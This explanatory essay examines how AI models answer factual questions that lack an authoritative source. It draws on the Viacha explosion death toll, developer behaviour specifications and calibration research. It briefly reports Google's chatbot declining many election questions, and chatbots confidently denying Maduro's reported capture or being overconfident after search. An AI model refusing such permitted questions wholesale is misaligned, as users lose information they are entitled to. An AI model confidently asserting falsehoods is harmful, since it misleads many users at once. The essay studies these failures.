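# What AI systems should do when no authoritative source is available for a factual question

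## What counts as having no authoritative source?

An authoritative source on a factual question is a person or body whose answer people can reasonably treat as settling it, given its access to the facts, competence and track record. Most everyday factual questions have one. A national statistics office publishes a country's birth rate, and a handbook lists the melting points of metals. Other questions have none, or none yet, because the event happened an hour ago, scientists disagree, part of the public distrusts the responsible body, or hardly anyone has written about the place in question. People now put such questions to AI language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and their developers have to choose how the models respond. A model can follow the experts or officials, decline to answer, or piece together an answer from several separate sources.

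On 4 September 2026 an explosion hit an army barracks in Viacha, a Bolivian city near La Paz. Suppose someone had asked a model an hour later how many people had died. A web search might have found *Explosion at Bolivian military barracks injures at least 58* (2026), an AFP report in The New Indian Express that was published about an hour after the blast, if its time stamp is in Indian time. By then Defence Minister Ernesto Justiniano had reported at least 58 people injured and mentioned preliminary reports of deaths, but would not confirm a death toll. His ministry had earlier announced that the explosion had injured no one.

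The count then climbed for more than three weeks. Late that evening the minister confirmed two deaths and at least seven missing people, according to *Confirman muertos y decenas de heridos tras explosión en cuartel de Viacha* (2026), from the Bolivian radio network Erbol. Three days after the blast, The Straits Times' *Bolivia confirms 7 deaths, others still missing after military base explosion* (2026) put the toll at seven, and some nine hours later Geo News' *Bolivia military base blasts death toll rises to nine, dozens remain hospitalised* (2026) put it at nine. The figure of 15 came only on 29 September, when, as eju.tv's *Fiscalía entrega los restos de los seis militares desaparecidos* (2026) reported, prosecutors handed the remains of the last six victims to their families after genetic tests. The earlier figures may all have been accurate counts of confirmed deaths, but they did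 not show how many people had died. A model that repeated the latest number without saying that it covered only confirmed deaths would have given a wrong answer for 25 days.

### What makes a source authoritative

Philosophers use "testimony" to mean anything one person tells another, in speech or in writing. Most human knowledge rests on it. Lipton observed in *The Epistemology of Testimony* (1998) that people depend on the word of others even for their own date of birth and for the belief that the earth is round. David Hume, quoted in Gelfert's *Testimony* (2018), wrote that no kind of reasoning is "more common, more useful, and even necessary to human life".

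Speakers can be mistaken or insincere, though, and philosophers disagree about what entitles a hearer to believe them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* (2006) describes two camps. Reductionists hold that trust in testimony needs support from other sources, such as perception, memory and inference. Anti-reductionists hold that testimony can justify belief in its own right, so a hearer may accept it unless there is a reason to doubt it. In Viacha, both views would have led to much the same conclusion, because the ministry gave hearers a reason to doubt it when it reported no injuries and then 58.

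In Plato's *Meno*, travellers rely on a guide, and the question is whether he must know the road or whether a true belief about it is enough. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science treats this as an early problem about learning from others. The travellers cannot inspect the guide's mind, but they can ask whether he has been down the road before (access), whether he can read the terrain (competence), and how earlier parties fared with him (record). Islamic scholars developed a discipline for examining a source's record. Before they accepted a report of the Prophet's words or deeds as authentic, they examined every link in the chain of people who had passed it on.

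Accountability also makes a source more trustworthy, because a body that must answer for its mistakes has a reason to avoid them and to correct them in public. The early figures from Viacha were weak both because they were hasty and because they came from the ministry responsible for the barracks. By the end of September, prosecutors were planning to question former defence ministers and military commanders about the blast. The prosecutors' own statement of 29 September was more reliable, because they had the remains and genetic samples from the victims' parents, and the families would have noticed an error.

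A source is also authoritative only on a particular question at a particular time. The commander of a base is a good authority on who was on duty, but not on who is dead until the search is over.

### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model is a program that learns to continue text by training on an enormous quantity of it, and it also learns many of the facts in that text. The training material ends at a cutoff date, so the model contains nothing about later events. A question about a later event will produce either a response that the answer is unknown or an answer based on outdated information.

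The usual remedy is retrieval, in which the software around the model runs a web search and gives the model the text of some pages along with the user's question. The model writes an answer from those pages and what it learned in training. Search costs money and takes time, so most chatbots do not run one for every question. An automatic routing step estimates from the wording and context whether a search is needed, and the companies do not disclose how that step works. An answer can go wrong because no search took place, because the search fetched poor pages, or because the model misused good ones.

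### Five situations

"There is no authoritative source" can describe quite different situations, and a sensible response in one may be a poor response in another.

Sometimes nobody has reported yet. A rescue crew or a hospital may already have a count that no outlet has published. That was plausibly the position in Viacha in the first hour, and a fresh search ten minutes later might have changed the answer. (Where people publish little at all, the gap can last for years and unreliable pages may fill it, a condition that researchers call a data void.)

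At other times nobody knows the answer. In the early hours of 5 September, the base commander, Antonio Amaru, released the names of 14 people whom rescuers had not located. Erbol's *Más de una decena de efectivos militares permanece sin localizar* (2026) reports that he stressed it was not a list of the dead. No search could have found a final toll that night because the evidence for one did not yet exist. A model could still have reported the confirmed deaths and the 14 names as a rough indication of how far the toll might rise.

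Competent bodies may also disagree. After an ambulance exploded in Pakistan's Sindh province in October 2026, a local official put the death toll at nine while the Associated Press reported at least 10, according to EconoTimes' *Pakistan Ambulance Blast Toll Diverges as Sindh Orders Inquiry* (2026). The two figures cannot both be right about the same moment, although a count of "at least nine" would have been compatible with ten deaths.

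An official body's statement may not settle a question if part of the public distrusts the body or its independence is in doubt. Xinhua's *Explosion leaves 7 dead, 17 injured in south China* (2026) reported a blast in the Guangxi region on 11 June and attributed the figures to local authorities. Xinhua is China's state news agency, and local authorities may have to answer for safety failures in their own district. This doesn't show that the count was wrong. But because Xinhua repeated the officials' figures, a model that cites both is citing one source, which gives little reassurance to a reader who doubts the officials.

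Finally, a good source may exist that the model did not find. In January 2026, hours after the United States captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in a raid, the magazine Wired asked several chatbots about it. News organizations had already reported the capture, but ChatGPT answered, "That didn't happen." Perplexity, an AI search service, also rejected the premise and suggested that any sensational claims probably came from misinformation.

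Wired called such answers "expected behavior" because the version of ChatGPT it used had a training cutoff of September 2024. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University disputed that in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026). Its staff asked ChatGPT the same question two days after the raid, and it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI, the developer, is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center attributed the difference to whether the software had run a search, and called the failure "a product defect". Search engines also had more pages to find by then, so the comparison is not a clean experiment. The Tow Center's conclusion is still the better one, because Wired's explanation fits a model without web access, and the companies advertise web access. Better software could not have produced the final toll in Viacha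 on the first night, but it could have answered the Maduro question correctly at once, so that failure was a fault of the system rather than a gap in human knowledge.

### Why a model often cannot tell them apart

A model can't tell several of these situations apart from its search results alone. If a search finds no death toll, it may be that nobody has counted the dead, that nobody has published the count, or that the search missed it. A search can also miss a disagreement. If it returned only the local official's figure for the Sindh explosion, the disputed toll would look settled. The model can truthfully report that its search found nothing, or found one figure, but saying that nobody knows the toll is a much stronger claim.

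Some experimental evidence suggests that models confuse questions that have no determinable answer with questions that are beyond their own abilities. In *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models more than 3,500 questions. The models could answer a question, label it as having no determinable answer, or label it as having an answer that was beyond them. Each label received an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if a model catches most of the relevant cases and seldom applies the label wrongly. On questions that demand factual knowledge, Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 72.0 for recognizing unanswerable questions and 29.0 for recognizing its own limits. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 was more even, at 74.2 and 67.4.

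Extra reasoning did not reliably help. On mathematical problems, the ordinary version of one large Qwen3 model scored 84.8 for recognizing its own limits, while the version that reasons at length before answering scored 0.0. Ren and colleagues suspect that training for reasoning teaches a model to treat every problem as solvable, so that when it fails, it attributes its failure to the question. Their test is indirect evidence about the five situations, because the models had no web search and many of the unanswerable questions were merely ambiguous or incomplete. The models also date from 2024 and 2025 and have been replaced by stronger ones. But the ambiguity that search creates does not depend on a model's strength, because a more capable model that receives the same empty search results has no more evidence unless it searches again.

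### Three policies and the idea of calibration

Deference means adopting a view because an expert or institution holds it, or because it is the consensus, meaning that a large majority of people competent to judge the question share it. In Viacha, it would have meant repeating the defence ministry's injury figures, first zero and then 58. Deference is as reliable as its source, and it gives no guidance when there is no such source or when two sources conflict.

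Abstention means declining to give an answer, for example by saying "I don't know". Usually, the model attaches a confidence to its answer and withholds the answer if that confidence falls below a threshold. The threshold is the probability of being right above which answering is better than abstaining. In the first hour, the Bolivian minister abstained on the death toll but still told people how many were hurt.

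Triangulation means inferring what is true from several sources, weighted by their reliability and independence. Sources are independent if their errors are unrelated, whatever the truth is, so they can't copy each other or a common origin. A hospital's admissions records and the barracks' duty roster are close to independent. Ten newspapers that print the same AFP report count as one source.

Abstention and triangulation both rely on probabilities, which are useful only if they are well calibrated, meaning that stated confidence matches accuracy. If a model assigns 70% confidence to each of 100 claims and about 70 of them are true, it is well calibrated at that level; if only 50 are true, it is overconfident. Suppose a developer lets a model answer only when its confidence is at least 80%, and expects at most one answer in five to be wrong. If claims given 80% confidence are true only 60%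 of the time, two in five of those answers will be wrong. Good calibration does not imply knowledge, however. A forecaster who gives 50% to every yes-or-no question, when half of the answers are yes, is perfectly calibrated but provides no useful information.

### One policy in millions of conversations

A human adviser who chooses the wrong policy misleads a handful of clients. Suppose 1,000 people put the same question to 1,000 separate advisers, each of whom is wrong one time in ten, for unrelated reasons. About 100 people will come away with a false belief, and the other 900 can correct them. If all 1,000 instead ask a single model that has the same error rate and gives everyone the same answer, the average number of errors is the same, but one time in ten everyone is misled and no one is left to notice. Real chatbots vary somewhat from one conversation to the next, as ChatGPT did over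 Maduro, so the single-model case is an extreme.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its model Claude to behave, makes a related point. Because so many people send Claude similar messages, its decisions about how to respond are "more like policies than individual choices". Its example is a question about dangerous household chemicals, where a few of the people asking might misuse the answer. The same reasoning applies to a question about a death toll, so a rule for answering it has to be judged by its results over everyone who asks.

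Economists and computer scientists study shared errors as "algorithmic monoculture", which Kleinberg and Raghavan formalized in 2021. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), they showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements would. If n forecasters have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a correlation of about 0.68 between copies of the same model, which makes ten copies equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. A simulated market of ten such copies was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for one copy alone. The difference is within the margin of error, so the market may not have reduced accuracy, but there was no measured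 gain from adding nine copies.

Asking a different company's model is of limited help because models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even across companies, so models may not become more independent as they become more accurate.

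How much of this agreement is excessive is debatable. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) shows that the answer depends on what one assumes independent answers would look like and on which models and questions one includes. The 33% baseline assumes that all wrong options are equally tempting. If some of them would tempt almost anyone, part of the excess comes from the questions. People who ask the same chatbot the same question within the same hour are a simpler case, because their answers all come from one model and often from the same few web pages.

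## What do developers and governments ask of models?

Anthropic and OpenAI each publish a document that describes how their models should behave, and train their models to follow it. The US government has written its own requirements for the models that federal agencies buy. All three want models to answer truthfully and be open about uncertainty. They differ on how far a model should follow experts and officials, and they give little guidance on how to recognize a reliable source.

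### How far to trust experts and officials

Anthropic gives its models a good deal of freedom to disagree with authorities. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026 and still on its website in late November, Anthropic asks Claude for calibrated uncertainty based on evidence and sound reasoning, even where this conflicts with the position of an official scientific or government body. Claude should also "disagree with experts when it has good reason to". Anthropic does not define a good reason. It generally prefers to explain its aims and let the model use its judgement, because rigid rules fail in unforeseen situations. It concedes that this approach makes behaviour harder to predict and evaluate.

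But Anthropic also writes in the constitution that, because Claude talks to so many people, it wants Claude to be wary of promoting its own views and to help people weigh the evidence for themselves. Claude may still call a claim false. When Claude disagrees with a health agency, one way to satisfy both demands is to give the agency's position first and then its own assessment, with the evidence for each.

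OpenAI stays closer to the consensus. In the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) told its models to answer factual questions with "evidence-based information from reliable sources" and to emphasize the positions with the strongest scientific support. When there are several perspectives, a model should give each attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support". In one example, a user believes that the earth is flat, and the model first cites the scientific consensus. If the user mentions that the horizon looks flat, the model explains that the hull of a departing ship disappears before its masts. If the user only insists, the model repeats that scientists disagree with the user and does not try to persuade them.

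A view can be widely accepted even when the best evidence is against it. Suppose nearly all doctors prescribe a drug on the strength of small, old trials, and then a large, careful trial finds that it does nothing. The view that the drug works deserves most of the space in an answer if acceptance is the criterion, but the new trial may deserve more if evidence is. OpenAI named both criteria and did not explain which should prevail. Under Anthropic's rule the evidence prevails, but that helps only if the model can judge a trial about as well as the doctors can, and defenders of deference to experts question that assumption.

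The US government's wording is more general. President Trump's July 2025 executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", contains a "truth-seeking" principle. In December, the White House budget office restated the principle in its guidance to agencies on applying the order, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). Models must prioritize "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and must "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". The second requirement suits the first night in Viacha, when a model would have had to tell its user that the death toll was uncertain. But the principle doesn't specify which information is reliable when an agency's own finding contradicts outside research.

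### Answering, hedging and declining

Neither company regards silence as a safe default. Anthropic wrote that "unhelpfulness is never trivially 'safe'", and it condemned "epistemic cowardice", meaning deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy or to placate people. For example, "The death toll is uncertain" was a fair answer on the night of the explosion. A month later, after the genetic tests, it would have been an evasion if the model gave it only to avoid a quarrel with a user who disputed the figure.

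Anthropic's definition of deception also affects how a model should report a provisional figure, because it covers technically true statements and misleading implications if they are meant to create a false impression. A model following Anthropic's constitution would have labelled the early tolls from Viacha as counts of confirmed deaths.

OpenAI included a section called "Express uncertainty" in the 2025 edition, with a ranking of five possible outcomes from best to worst:

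1. a confident right answer
2. a hedged right answer
3. no answer
4. a hedged wrong answer
5. a confident wrong answer

OpenAI's ranking discourages needless hedging, since a hedge makes a right answer less useful. But a model has to choose a response before it knows whether its answer is right, and the ranking does not show how much worse each outcome is than the one above it. The ranking is therefore consistent with different confidence thresholds for answering. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the model should answer whenever it is more than 50% confident. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm, the model should answer only when it is more than 90% confident.

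OpenAI's rule of thumb is that a model should mention uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, change what the user does. The greater the uncertainty and the more serious the consequences of a mistake, the more explicit the model should be. A model that lacks confidence can search for more information, hedge, or explain that it cannot give a confident answer. By default, it should use phrases such as "I think" and avoid percentages unless someone asks for them.

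One of OpenAI's examples comes close to a question with no authoritative source. A user asks why Acme, an invented company, wants to acquire another called XYZ. In the approved answer, the model mentions reports of Acme's interest, suggests possible motives and adds that neither company has confirmed anything. OpenAI rejected an answer that presents a motive as fact, and another in which the model replies that it is hard to say and that everything is speculation. The second reply may well be true, but the user learns nothing from it about the reports or the plausible motives. However, the example doesn't address the quality of the reports. If they all go back to one anonymous post, saying "there are reports" makes a rumour sound better founded than it is.

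OpenAI has since reorganized the document's guidance around five values, as it announced on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One of them is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). The new edition drops most of the rules on style (Constantin, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, 2026). The 2025 rules on uncertainty were among the honesty rules, so the cuts to the style rules may not have affected them.

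In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) judged the new edition "philosophically and practically similar" to the old one. His main new criticism was that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they do not show a model what to do in difficult cases. That matters for unsettled questions, where the wording about honesty is general and a model has to rely on the examples for hard choices.

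### Questions that models pass to officials

For elections, some companies have chosen an authority in advance. In 2024, OpenAI had ChatGPT refer Americans who asked how to vote to CanIVote.org, a website run by an association of state election officials. Google instead had its Gemini chatbot decline many election questions. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), published less than three weeks before the vote, describes referring people to voting information as one of the safeguards the company had continued to build on.

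Deferring to the responsible officials works unusually well for questions about how to vote because they set the facts they report, such as polling hours. An election office can still print a wrong address, but hardly anyone else is in a better position to know the right one.

The question of who won is harder because there is no official result on election night, and part of the public may distrust the one that eventually comes. In 2024 OpenAI referred people who asked ChatGPT for results to news organizations such as the Associated Press and Reuters, or to their election boards. OpenAI thus treated the news agencies as the best available authority until officials finished counting.

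Many other political questions have no equivalent office. Anthropic analysed 250,000 conversations from a single week and found that about 0.51% of US conversations on Claude's consumer app were specifically about elections or voting. Only about 0.01% included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for. People more often asked for information to help them decide, such as candidates' positions on an issue. A candidate's website is a good authority on the candidate's current promises, but a poor one on whether they have kept earlier ones.

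A blanket refusal like Google's would conflict with OpenAI's rule that "no topic is off limits". OpenAI argued in 2025 that refusing to discuss a polarizing subject is itself an agenda, because it implicitly endorses the status quo. For example, it said a model should describe the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and the massacre, and mention that discussion of them remains heavily censored in China. OpenAI therefore did not accept the Chinese government's silence as a reason for a model to avoid the subject. Most cases are less clear, and someone has to decide which sources to trust.

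### Who decides that a source is reliable?

Developers largely make that decision through the examples they choose. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for the population of Paraguay. In the approved answer, the model searches the web and gives approximately 6,972,807, a figure from Worldometer, a statistics website that draws on United Nations data. OpenAI rejected an answer of 6,109,644, from Paraguay's 2022 census, as probably out of date.

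The approved figure is 14% higher than the census figure. The difference in their dates can't fully explain the gap, because a country's population doesn't normally grow by 14% in two or three years. The census may have missed people, or the UN's estimate may be too high. The part of the approved answer that OpenAI printed doesn't mention that the sources disagree, and it gives the population to the last person, although OpenAI advised models in the same section to use round numbers when they are unsure. An instruction to use reliable sources doesn't resolve this case, because there are good reasons to consider both a national census and the UN reliable.

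Anthropic leaves more to Claude's judgement. Its constitution says that Anthropic may give Claude separate guidance on how to weight search results of differing reliability, but does not include that guidance. Readers therefore cannot tell from the constitution how Claude should choose between the census and the UN.

Businesses that build products on a model also have some influence. OpenAI placed its rules on uncertainty at the lowest of five levels of authority, where even the context of a conversation can override them. Its rule on objectivity was one level higher, so a business could override it with an explicit instruction, such as one to argue against affirmative action. OpenAI made an exception for products where people expect objectivity, especially ChatGPT. Anthropic lets businesses restrict Claude to certain topics, but not make it give users false information that could deceive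 them. Even with these limits, two people who ask the same model the same question through different products may get answers that differ in emphasis or amount of detail.

The US government leaves much of the evaluation to its vendors. Vought gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to add the order's principles to their policies for buying language models. At a minimum, a vendor must supply its acceptable use policy, a summary of how the model works and was tested, materials for users, and a way to report answers that violate the principles. An agency can also ask which standing instructions govern the model's answers when reliable information is "incomplete, contradictory, or subject to individual interpretation", and can request test scores on ambiguous questions and features that make the model cite its sources.

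If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract. But Vought set no minimum score and named no independent body to decide whether an answer was true. Hickok (2026) criticized the guidance in Lawfare for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office decides otherwise.

One advantage of vendor self-evaluation is that the government does not rule on every answer in disputes where it is a party. This protection is only partial because agency staff report violations and the agency can end the contract, which may make a vendor hesitate to let its model contradict the agency.

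### The case for a common standard

OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledge that developers do not always get the behaviour they ask for. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements in the developers' own rules, using each developer's own models as judges, and found gaps in compliance of up to 20%. The test was meant as a minimum requirement, since a model should at least satisfy its own developer's judge. A judge from the same company may share the tested model's blind spots, so the real gaps could be larger.

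*Truthful AI* (Evans et al., 2021) argued for standards of truthfulness that would apply across companies. Because lying requires an intent to deceive, which is hard to establish in a machine, the paper proposed that AI systems should instead avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that an AI system of its time should have been able to recognize as unacceptably likely to be false. Institutions would evaluate systems before and after release. It also argued that society could set more precise standards for AI than for people and raise them over time, and that the public would benefit from being able to rely on what AI systems say.

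This standard can apply to an unsettled question because it depends on what the model had grounds to believe. If a model had repeated the Bolivian ministry's first report that nobody was injured, and attributed it to the ministry, the mistake would have been excusable. After the minister reported 58 injured, repeating the first report as current would have been negligent.

But an evaluator who had to rule on the death toll that same night would have had no better evidence than the model. The evaluator could still check whether the model had reported its sources accurately. Once the facts about many such events were known, the evaluator could also check whether the model's confidence had been well calibrated.

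Evans and colleagues themselves warned that political interests could capture the evaluators and use a truthfulness standard for censorship or propaganda. The danger is greatest on unsettled questions, because outsiders have no accepted answer to check a ruling against. Evaluators would have less power to abuse if they could judge only how models report sources and how they answer questions that have since been settled, but then they could not correct a model's one-sided account of an ongoing dispute.

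## Can a model judge whether its answer is right?

All three policies need an estimate of how likely an answer is to be right. Abstention and triangulation use this estimate directly, and a model that defers needs it to judge whether the experts are more reliable on the question than it is. Researchers can extract such estimates from a language model in several ways and check them on questions with known answers. They can't run that check while a question has no accepted answer.

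### Scoring confidence

Suppose a model answers five questions and attaches a confidence to each answer.

| Question | Confidence | Answer | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | right | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 |
| 2 | 90% | right | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 |
| 3 | 60% | right | (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 |
| 4 | 60% | wrong | (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 |
| 5 | 60% | wrong | (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, so a perfectly calibrated model scores 0. To calculate it, researchers group answers into bins of similar confidence, find the gap in each bin, and weight each gap by the bin's share of the answers. If a model gives two answers at 90% confidence and both are right, the gap in that bin is 0.10. If it gives three more at 60% and only one is right, the gap in that bin is about 0.27. The ECE is then 2/5 × 0.10 + 3/5 × 0.27, or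 about 0.20.

The ECE depends on how the answers are grouped into bins. With all five answers in a single bin, the average confidence is 72% and the accuracy is 60%, so the ECE drops to 0.12. In their survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) warn that the choice of bins can change which of two methods looks better.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. It needs no bins, and lower is better. In the example it is 0.90 / 5 = 0.18. Misreporting confidence can't improve a model's expected Brier score. If the true chance of being right is q and the reported confidence is p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when p equals q.

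Now suppose the model states 60%, its average accuracy, for all five answers. Its ECE falls to 0, but its confidence no longer helps identify which answers are wrong. The Brier score partly reflects this loss, rising from 0.18 to 0.24. A third measure, AUROC, isolates it. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It falls from 0.83 with the original confidences to 0.5, the same as random guessing.

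### Ways to obtain a confidence

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every possible next token. Software can average the probabilities of the tokens in an answer to estimate the model's confidence. This takes almost no extra computation because the model computes the probabilities anyway, but companies often withhold them from outside users. The probabilities also apply to a particular wording, so if a model divides its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris", each answer looks uncertain even though both mean the same thing.

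The claim that language models largely know what they know goes back to a 2022 paper by Kadavath and colleagues, which found that sufficiently large models were approximately calibrated on multiple-choice questions when given a suitable prompt. In this format the answer is a single letter, so the model's probability isn't split among different wordings of the same answer.

After a model has learned to continue text, developers train it to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer, and this further training can damage its calibration. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five open models before and after this step on about 22,000 factual questions. Wrong answers with an average token probability of at least 95% became 10 to 35 times as common. The ECE of one model, Mistral-Nemo-12B, rose from 0.017 to 0.264. A ten-point drop in accuracy explains part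 of that increase, but most of it came from higher confidence. These were small models, and companies may train their largest ones differently.

A simpler method is to ask the model how confident it is, as a percentage. This works with any chatbot and adds only a few words to the answer. But the model generates the percentage as text, just as it generates the answer, and nothing guarantees that the percentage reflects the process that produced the answer. Lin and colleagues report that stated confidences tend to be high, round numbers and can shift with what the user seems to prefer.

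Another approach is to ask the same question several times and see how often the answers agree. Semantic entropy, a refinement of this idea, groups the answers by meaning. Two answers go in the same group if a second model judges that each implies the other. The entropy is −Σ p log p, where p is each group's share of the answers. If three of five answers give 1912 as the year of an event and two give 1915, the entropy is 0.67 (using natural logarithms). If all five give 1912, it is 0. Five samples take about five times as much computation as one, plus the computation needed to compare them.

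Agreement among a model's answers shows whether it wavers, but a model can also give the same wrong answer every time. When Huang and colleagues sampled each confident error ten more times, the model repeated the identical wrong answer for 68.4% of them. Semantic entropy's AUROC for separating right from wrong answers fell from 0.78 before the later training to 0.51 after it. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets nearly half of the unanimous answers were wrong. According to *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026), Farquhar and colleagues, who developed semantic entropy, had described confident errors as a separate phenomenon from the one it targets. On the Maduro question, a model whose training ended in 2024 would probably deny his capture in every sample if it didn't search. Its entropy would be close to 0, which could mislead a developer.

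Researchers with access to a model's internals can use a probe to estimate the model's confidence from its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its output. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) recorded the activations of six open models after each read a question but before it began to answer. For each model, they averaged the activations for questions it answered correctly, did the same for those it got wrong, and drew a line between the two averages. The position of a new question's activations along that line was the confidence score.

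Probes trained on trivia questions also worked on other factual subjects. Their AUROC was 10 to 22 points higher than the best alternative's on the birth years of notable people, and 4 to 15 points higher on Olympic medals. They failed on mathematical word problems, as did every other method in the comparison. Training on 160 labelled examples was enough for robust results, but building a probe requires access to the model's internals. These probes used only the question as input, so their scores could not reflect anything the model found later in a search.

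Probes can catch some of the stable falsehoods that repeated sampling misses. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) compared probes with semantic entropy, a repeated-sampling method, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Semantic entropy scored 0.58 on the AUROC scale, and the probes scored between 0.77 and 0.92.

### How well recent models do

The best recent models are fairly good at estimating the chance that their answer is right when a question has a limited set of options. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 unpublished questions with four options each. Someone who guessed at random and always stated 25% confidence would get a Brier score of 0.1875, where lower is better. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute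 per question (0.105). Five models did worse than the random guesser, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which scored 0.367.

Fifty of the questions came close to having no available source. One was about the colour of a kiosk on a particular street corner in Madrid on 1 April 2026. It had a true answer, but the models had no way to find it. On such questions the strongest models usually stated 25% confidence and were right more often than that, so they were slightly underconfident. This is encouraging, because their stated confidence reflected their lack of evidence. But each question came with four options, which made 25% the obvious figure for a pure guess. Someone who asks how many people died in an explosion doesn't supply options, so a model that has no idea has no obvious percentage to state.

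Models can be far more overconfident about their ability to solve a hard problem. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 unproved conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The model then worked on them for about three weeks, using web search and many copies running in parallel. After the researchers removed flawed or already solved problems, 87 remained. The model's average stated chance of success was 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions, but it solved nine.

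The model's Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 it would have received for stating 50% every time. Its confidence was still somewhat informative, with an AUROC of 0.714. It solved three of the eight problems to which it had given 80–89%, but only two of the 42 to which it had given 50–59%.

The design makes the model look more overconfident than it is, because the model picked the problems it thought it was most likely to solve, and those tend to be ones where its estimate is too high. The model was also predicting whether it would find a proof, which is different from judging an answer it has already written. Nine solved conjectures are a remarkable result for mathematics, but the percentages were a poor guide to how many the model would solve.

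### Confidence after a search

To answer a question about a recent event, a model usually needs to search, and its confidence has to reflect the quality of what it finds. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested this with invented financial documents. Six leading models searched them to answer 41 questions, three times each, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. When the collection included irrelevant documents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave a confidence of 90 or more for 118 of its 123 answers. Its confidence in those 118 answers averaged 98%, but 81% of them were right.

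Anthropic's Fable 5 did better. Its answers at 90% confidence or above averaged 94% confidence, and 89% of them were right. It also gave six answers a confidence below 60%, and only one of those was right.

Across the six models, 72% of the wrong answers had a confidence of at least 80. Sánchez then found that the automatic grader had rejected some correct answers because of their format, such as an unexpected way of writing dates. A provisional regrading reduced the share to about 50%, so the models were probably less overconfident than they first appeared, though many confident errors remained. The collection was also closed and lacked the copied reports and outdated pages of the open web.

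Search can make a model both more accurate and more confident in its mistakes. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found this with Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, in *The Confidence Dichotomy*. On one set of factual questions, the model's accuracy rose from 15.5% without search to 43.1% after it was trained to search. On the questions it got wrong in every version of the experiment, its average confidence rose from 88% to 95%. A tool for running code had the opposite effect on confidence. On competition mathematics problems the model failed both with and without the tool, its confidence fell from about 97% to between 87% and 88% after training with the tool.

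Xuan and colleagues attribute the poor calibration to noise in search results. A program that crashes gives a clear sign of an error, but a web page on the right topic can look like support even if it doesn't contain the answer. They then trained small models with rewards for both correct answers and well-judged confidence. This cut expected calibration error (ECE), a measure of the gap between confidence and accuracy, by up to 68% with little loss of accuracy, so the problem is at least partly a matter of training.

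The timing of a confidence rating also matters. In *DualStake*, Xu, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked small research agents, which search in several rounds, how confident they were after the last search and again after writing the answer. The earlier rating better predicted whether the answer was right. If larger models behave the same way, a chatbot should assess its evidence before it writes its reply.

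### When nobody could answer

A low confidence doesn't show why a model is unsure. Imagine ten models that all fit the training data equally well. If each gives a claim a 50% chance, the data leave the question open. If five give it 99% and five give it 1%, the average is still 50%, but the disagreement shows that the individual models lack knowledge that more data could supply. Statisticians express this as a sum:

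total uncertainty = average uncertainty of the individual models + disagreement among them

The first term is often called data uncertainty and the second model uncertainty. A chatbot normally runs on a single model, so there are no other models' answers to compare. Lin and colleagues point out that the second term is then zero, and the calculation wrongly counts the model's ignorance as uncertainty in the question itself.

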